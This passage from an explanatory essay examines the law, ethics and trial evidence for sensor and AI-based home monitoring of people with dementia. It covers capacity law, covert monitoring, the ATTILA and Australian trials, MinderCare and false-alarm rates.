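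If she does lack capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would do. They must take account of her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity. They must therefore consider both Dworkin's evidence and Dresser's, which the Act does not rank. An advance decision is binding only when it refuses medical treatment, so Ruth's document would carry weight but would not be binding. Her son cannot decide for her just because he is next of kin. He can if she appointed him under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, but only once she lacks capacity. The Court of Protection can rule on disputes.

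Research has stricter rules under the same Act. If a participant without capacity shows signs of resistance, researchers must generally stop what they are doing, unless it protects the person from harm or pain. They must also let the person leave the project if she indicates in any way that she wants to. If a participant without capacity had kept unplugging an English team's sensors, the team would have had to treat that as a possible objection, however confused she seemed.

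In the United States, the rules vary by state. A durable power of attorney stays valid after the person loses capacity. A health care power of attorney normally lets the agent decide only after that loss, and the agent should follow the person's known wishes before falling back on best interests. A financial power of attorney may let a son sign the contract for a monitor, but that does not by itself let him decide whether his mother lives with it. Most states also let relatives make medical decisions without any document, but a motion sensor bought online may not count as medical care. A court can appoint a guardian to take over many or all personal decisions, but this is a drastic way to settle a dispute about a camera, and courts usually have to consider less restrictive options first. A growing number of states recognise supported decision-making agreements, in which the person chooses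 a helper but still makes the decisions. Texas passed the first such law in 2015.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014, the UN committee that oversees the convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making with support. Where nobody can establish what a person wants even after significant effort, the committee said others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of on their best interests. Many governments do not accept that the convention requires this. The United Kingdom has ratified it but keeps the best-interests test, and the United States has signed it without ratifying it. Under the committee's approach,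 Ruth's son would have to show that she wanted the sensors rather than that they were good for her, and both her document and her tears would be evidence.

### Monitoring in secret

A monitor can be secret to different degrees. A woman may have agreed to a sensor and forgotten it, in which case she needs a reminder. Or her family may have put it where she won't look, never mentioned it, or told her it was a night light. Those are choices somebody else made to avoid her reaction. Moving a sensor somewhere "slightly more obscured" because a resident touched it is a small step toward hiding it from the resident.

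Hiding a sensor from a woman with dementia removes the evidence that every other safeguard relies on, because nobody can watch for signs that she objects to something she doesn't know about. There is still a serious argument for hiding it. If seeing the sensor upsets her but being recorded does not, hiding it removes the only harm she feels, and Dresser's test, which looks at present distress, could permit that. But discovering a hidden sensor can do particular damage. Berridge and colleagues list distrust, anxiety and paranoia among the risks of monitoring at home. If she insists that somebody is watching her, she may be right, and her family would have to admit it or let her doctor treat a true belief as a symptom.

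The Mental Capacity Act has no special rule for covert monitoring, so the ordinary ones apply. Hiding a device from a parent who has capacity takes away a decision that is legally theirs. If the parent lacks capacity, the family should be able to explain why an open device would not do. Hidden microphones can also break the American recording laws described earlier. Illinois and Minnesota have a clearer rule for cameras in the rooms of long-term care residents. A representative may consent for a resident who cannot understand the monitoring, unless the resident has affirmatively objected. A resident's present refusal therefore overrides a relative's judgment, but residents can refuse only if somebody has told them about the camera.

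Families sometimes hide a camera because they suspect a paid carer of theft or cruelty. Since the camera is being hidden from the carer, the resident can often be told about it, preferably at a good time of day. Whatever the reason, a hidden monitor is easier to defend if the family has tried an open one, has a specific danger in mind, sets a date for removing it, and lets somebody outside the family review it. Hiding the sensors from the 84-year-old woman would have failed this test, because her recordings could not have led anyone to come and help her.

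## Is the benefit large enough to justify the intrusion?

Unlike the research sensors in the 84-year-old woman's home, most monitors promise the person something, such as faster help after a fall or a longer stay at home. Courts and data-protection regulators in Europe judge such promises by a test of proportionality. Applied to a home monitor, the argument runs like this:

1. Continuous monitoring intrudes on a person's privacy, so whoever installs it needs a justification.
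2. The justification holds only if the aim matters, the system achieves it, and nothing less intrusive would achieve it about as well.
3. Monitoring that fails any of these conditions is therefore unjustified.

Whether the benefit justifies the intrusion matters most for people who never agreed to monitoring, or who agreed and have forgotten. A man who understands a bed sensor and wants one may have it even if it does little for him, just as he may buy vitamins that don't help him.

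### Does the aim matter?

Leroi, Woolham and colleagues (2013), in *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, list the benefits that supporters claimed for home technology in England: less need for home care, fewer unnecessary hospital admissions, and later moves into care homes. Delaying a move matters because people with dementia generally prefer to stay at home, and their quality of life tends to worsen after they move.

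According to the UK Dementia Research Institute (UK DRI), one in five hospital admissions of people with dementia is preventable. Monitoring could therefore prevent at most a fifth of these admissions, and in practice fewer, because a sensor would not catch every preventable one.

Relief for the family is also a benefit, but a weaker reason to record another adult's life around the clock. That reason becomes stronger when an exhausted carer would otherwise give up and the person would have to move.

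### The ATTILA trial

The best test of whether home technology keeps people with dementia out of care homes is ATTILA, a randomised trial in 11 parts of England. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which recruited 495 people between 2013 and 2016. All had diagnosed or suspected dementia and qualified for council care. Their average age was 81, and about half lived with their carer.

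The team randomly divided the participants into two groups, and everyone was then assessed for the devices they needed. The 248 people in one group were to receive all the suitable devices, such as fall detectors, door sensors, reminders and location trackers. The 247 in the other could have only basic items, mainly smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. Over two years of follow-up, 200 people moved into care.

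The main result is a hazard ratio comparing the rates at which the two groups moved into care. A ratio below 1 favours the full package. *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*, the trial's full report, gives an unadjusted ratio of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01), while the journal article gives 0.75. By chance, the people with the full package started out slightly more able to manage daily tasks. Adjusting for this changed the ratio to 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12), so the full package may have cut the rate of moving into care by as much as 37% or raised it by as much as 12%.

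The team had planned the trial to detect a fall in the share of people entering care from 50% to 35%. If the two rates stay in proportion over time, that corresponds to a hazard ratio of

ln(0.65) / ln(0.50) ≈ 0.62,

which lies just outside the interval. ATTILA is therefore good evidence against the large benefit that the team had hoped for, but a smaller one remains possible.

The reasons for moving were more mixed. Fewer people with the full package than in the other group moved because they could no longer manage daily tasks (14 against 29) or because of wandering (5 against 13), but more moved because of concerns about safety (12 against 4). Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made families more aware of danger and so shortened some people's time at home. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the team compared many reasons.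 Almost the same number of people in each group had falls serious enough for the team to record (86 and 88).

The people with dementia who had the full package also rated their own health lower. Over two years they gained 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years, equivalent to losing about 38 days of full health. Their carers' ratings showed no such difference. Many participants' ratings were missing, and the change in scores since the start did not differ between the groups, so this is a reason to ask people directly in future trials rather than proof of harm.

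Carers did not measurably benefit either. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) found no significant difference in carers' burden, depression or anxiety over the first 24 weeks, even among those who lived with the person. Their average burden at the start was about 29 out of 88, which left limited room for improvement. About half the sample had dropped out by two years, so the team did not analyse the later data and could have missed a benefit that began only when someone started to wander.

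ATTILA tested the equipment that councils were installing a decade ago. Most of it reacted to a single event, such as a fall or an open door, and did not learn what was normal for the person. The two packages also differed less than their names suggest, costing an average of £322 and £214 per person, and the devices often did not match people's assessed needs. *Differences in assistive technology installed for people with dementia living at home* (Curnow, Rush and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of 451 participants, found that living arrangements and carer support influenced the choice of device more than the person's risk or memory score. Location trackers, for instance, went most often to people who lived with somebody. That may be sensible, because somebody has to respond, but it meant that people living alone, whom nobody would see leaving, were less likely to get one.

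### Why devices went unused

ATTILA included an ethnography, reported in *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021). A researcher observed the ordinary lives of ten people with dementia and ten carers in nine households that had received the full package, making 60 visits totalling 208 hours.

Violet Draper had a pendant that was supposed to detect falls, but she often forgot to wear it or took it off in the evening. When she fell, it didn't go off, and she didn't press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Her son exchanged it for a wrist model and reminded her every day to press the button. In her next fall she broke her leg, and the automatic detection failed again. This time she remembered the button, thanks in large part to her son's daily reminders, which a list of installed devices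 would not include.

Some devices were unnecessary. Michael and Mary Stewart, a couple who both had dementia, did not notice their electronic calendar-clock and instead read the date from a set of wooden blocks. Sam Brown, who had MCI, switched off a recorded reminder to lock the front door because it annoyed the rest of the household. He left the silent box by the door, where the sight of it still reminded him, a benefit that counting active devices would have missed.

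Other people rejected the equipment. Lillian Campbell pulled out the cable of the sensor under her mattress, a fairly unobtrusive device. Her son then bought security cameras, which were much more intrusive, for the downstairs rooms where she lived and watched them from upstairs.

Better software would solve few of these problems. It could detect more falls without anyone pressing a button, but it would not make Violet Draper willing to wear the device or give Lillian Campbell a say in what replaced the bed sensor.

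### Trials of newer systems

The closest thing to a randomised trial of AI monitoring for the older adult's own benefit is an Australian study, *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025). It tested a platform that uses motion, door and other sensors to score five areas of daily living: mobility, getting up and down, hygiene, dressing and preparing meals. The platform compares each score with a baseline from the person's first 21 days. Care agencies aimed to check the results every working day, and relatives could see them too.

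The team considered 1,086 clients, of whom 195 joined. The analysis covers 130 of them, with an average age of 82. After six months, the monitored group scored 0.045 higher on a measure of quality of life that includes safety, dignity and social contact (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.089). That is a little over half of the 0.08 difference the team had considered important when planning the trial. At 12 months the difference was 0.031 and no longer statistically significant. General health, depression and the ability to manage daily tasks did not differ between the groups at either point.

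Lu and colleagues think the pandemic may have hidden a lasting benefit, since most of the 12-month surveys took place under restrictions. But the benefit may never have been large. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who had agreed to monitoring may have wanted it to work. The trial excluded anyone too impaired to consent and did not report participants' cognitive scores, so it is mainly evidence about frail older people without severe impairment.

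An earlier English trial had a similar result. Telecare did not reduce hospital use or moves into care homes, but it slowed the decline in mental quality of life over a year, according to Lariviere and colleagues. That trial did not specifically recruit people with dementia either. Neither ATTILA nor the Australian trial gives separate results for people with MCI, the group for whom vendors can most easily promise prevention.

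Two American randomised trials studied carers instead. *Evaluating In-Home Assistive Technology for Dementia Caregivers* (Chen, Scheffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which connects home sensors to AI software that alerts a carer to worrying changes from normal patterns. *In-Home Assistive Technology Protects Dementia Caregivers From Worsening Sleep Efficiency* (Scheffer, Levan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system helped carers maintain their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that they spend asleep. Staff of Care Daily, the company that collaborated on the trials, co-wrote both papers. Better sleep is a substantial benefit for a carer who listens all night for the front door, but the finding cannot by itself justify monitoring a person with dementia who objects.

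The UK DRI's smart-home programme will produce the most relevant evidence for dementia. Its MinderCare service combines door, movement and appliance sensors and a bed mat with software that looks for signs of infection, poor sleep and changed routines, and nurses follow up the alerts. Jeyasingh-Jacob, Tecilla and colleagues (*MinderCare*, 2026) had enrolled 132 people by September 2026, of whom 103 were still using the service. Most of the other 29 had died or moved into a care home. There are no outcome results yet because the team will not close its database for analysis until early 2027.

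ISRCTN's *MinderCare* (2025), the study's entry in a public registry, describes how the team will use health records to find similar people who receive ordinary care, then compare how many days each group spends alive and out of hospital over 12 months. Someone who spends 20 days in hospital and dies on day 300 would count for about 280 days. The measure is hard to manipulate, but a day in a care home presumably counts as much as a day at home, so the team also tracks moves into care.

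Comparing MinderCare patients with similar people found through records is weaker than a randomised trial, because records can match people by age and past admissions but not by whether they have a relative who encourages them to accept help. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the sensors from that of the nurses. If MinderCare patients do better, the reason may be regular contact with a nurse who knows them, which could be provided without sensors. Jeyasingh-Jacob and colleagues report that MinderCare already has funding to continue and expand beyond 2026, although its results are not yet known. England did the same with telecare, which government targets promoted as widely as possible years before the ATTILA trial.

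### How many false alarms?

Whether monitoring works also depends on how often it cries wolf. The five scores in the Australian platform suggest a simple example. Suppose software tracks five independent, normally distributed daily measures and sends an alert when any of them is more than 2 standard deviations from the person's average. On an ordinary day, each measure has a 4.55% chance of exceeding that limit, so the chance of at least one alert is

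1 − (1 − 0.0455)⁵ ≈ 0.21.

That is about 76 alerts a year for a person with nothing wrong. A threshold near 2.7 would reduce them to about one a month, but would miss more real changes. If an infection shifts one measure by exactly 2 standard deviations, the lower threshold has a 50% chance of catching the change on any given day, and the higher one has about a 25% chance.

Waiting for a second unusual day also reduces alerts. The Australian agencies contacted a client or case manager only when scores were unexpected two days in a row. The last row of the table is based on a strict version of that rule, in which the same measure must be unusual on both days.

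| Alert rule | False alerts a year | Catches the change on day one | Catches it within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure beyond 2 | 76 | 50% | 99% |
| Any measure beyond 2.7 | 12 | 24% | 86% |
| Same measure beyond 2 on two days running | 4 | 0% | 73% |

The two-day rule works for an infection that develops slowly, but it is useless for someone lying on the bathroom floor. A system meant to detect both needs a separate rule for each.

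This calculation treats the measures as independent, but in real homes a bad night affects several at once, which would group false alerts into fewer days. Other complications add alerts. For example, a baseline of only 21 days gives the software just a rough estimate of what is normal, which raises the number of false alerts from 76 to about 100.

Staff in the Australian trial recorded 284 decisions to contact somebody about 73 participants, or about four each. That is close to what chance would produce under the strict two-day rule. The platform's actual thresholds may have been different and staff did not have to log every contact, so nobody can tell from these numbers how many contacts followed a real problem.

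A system can do much better if it looks for one specific event. *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies* (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules about the order of door and movement signals to detect people leaving home at night. Over 365 nights in 94 households, the system sent 200 alerts, about two per household. The team confirmed 91.2% as real outings, and about 15% were routine. The average outing lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes, long enough for an alert to matter. The study does not report how many outings the system missed or whether the alerts prevented any harm.

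People can also filter out false alarms, as MinderCare's monitoring team does before anything reaches a nurse. This spares the family interruptions, but it means that staff look at the data more often. According to LifeArc's *MinderCare*, the team reviews the data every day. LifeArc, the charity that helps to fund the study, says that privacy is maintained because no device records sound or video. That is a fair description of physical privacy, but people still lose informational privacy when strangers check their sleep, breathing and movements.

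### Would something less intrusive do?

ATTILA is better evidence on whether extra monitoring justifies the intrusion than on whether technology works at all, because its control group had basic detectors and alarms that do not transmit information about daily life. The trial did not show that adding more devices kept people at home longer. Howard and colleagues note that the basic devices may themselves prevent harm. A family choosing between a pendant and a full set of sensors therefore has good reason to ask for evidence that the extra devices help, and for dementia that evidence does not yet exist.

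Some alternatives collect information only when another person is present. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* describes a service in Brittany for people over 75. After each visit, a home care aide answered questions on a phone about how the person was managing. Software used the answers to predict the risk of an emergency visit in the next 7 to 14 days and alerted a nurse. The person could see who was observing them, and nobody watched at night. But such a system needs regular visits and cannot detect a fall that happens between them.

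Another option is to use less equipment, and MinderCare lets participants choose fewer sensors or just the sleep mat. If the results show that the mat alone provides most of the useful alerts, the other sensors will be hard to justify. But the mat is in the bedroom, so some people might prefer a door sensor and no mat.

Which option is less intrusive also depends on the person. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* describes a man with rapidly worsening dementia who refused all home care but was able to keep living alone with the help of sensors. He apparently found the sensors less intrusive than daily visits from a carer.

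### What the trials did not measure

Trials report averages, which can hide rare but important benefits. If a sensor brings help to one woman within an hour of a fall instead of the next day, that may matter more to her than anything a questionnaire measures, yet it would hardly change the average time to care-home admission. Staff, relatives and users interviewed for *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* said that sensors had shortened waits for help after a fall, and they also described alerts about cold rooms. Many people who lived with sensors reported feeling safe, which is itself a benefit.

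But monitoring can reassure carers falsely. Lauren Smith, a carer in the ATTILA ethnography who lived in a different county from her father, had "peace of mind" because an app showed him moving around his living room. The researcher hardly ever saw him leave his chair. On a later visit, she and Lauren watched the dog jump onto the couch in front of the sensor, which suggested that the app had been recording the dog's movements. The app relieved Lauren's worry, but it was worse for her father than no information because it gave her a reason not to ask whether he was getting up.

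The same study describes harms that no trial outcome would capture. Arthur Clyde's son used to visit at the weekend to check that his father had eaten. After Arthur received a fall detector, his son telephoned instead. William Anansi had a GPS tracker that was meant to let him go out freely. When he went to a market for his favourite Caribbean food, his daughter located him through the call centre and told him to come home. He had already had lunch, so the loss was small, but a few such calls might make someone stop going.

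Quality-of-life questionnaires can miss these changes. The health measure in ATTILA covers areas such as mobility, pain and anxiety, and has no question about privacy. The Australian measure comes closer because it includes dignity and social participation, but nobody asked participants whether they had stopped inviting a friend or started dressing differently. The registry entry for MinderCare lists interviews, the number of alerts per person and serious events that the system missed, but no separate measure of outings or visitors.

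The sensors could help fill this gap. In the American study of 13 smart homes described earlier, the sensors ran for at least a month before families received the app. A team could use the front-door sensor to compare outings and visitors in that month with the months after relatives gained access. Randomly varying the date of access would keep the weather or a worsening illness from explaining the difference. This comparison would show whether people go out less once their relatives can see the door data, but not whether their behavior had already changed when the sensors were installed.
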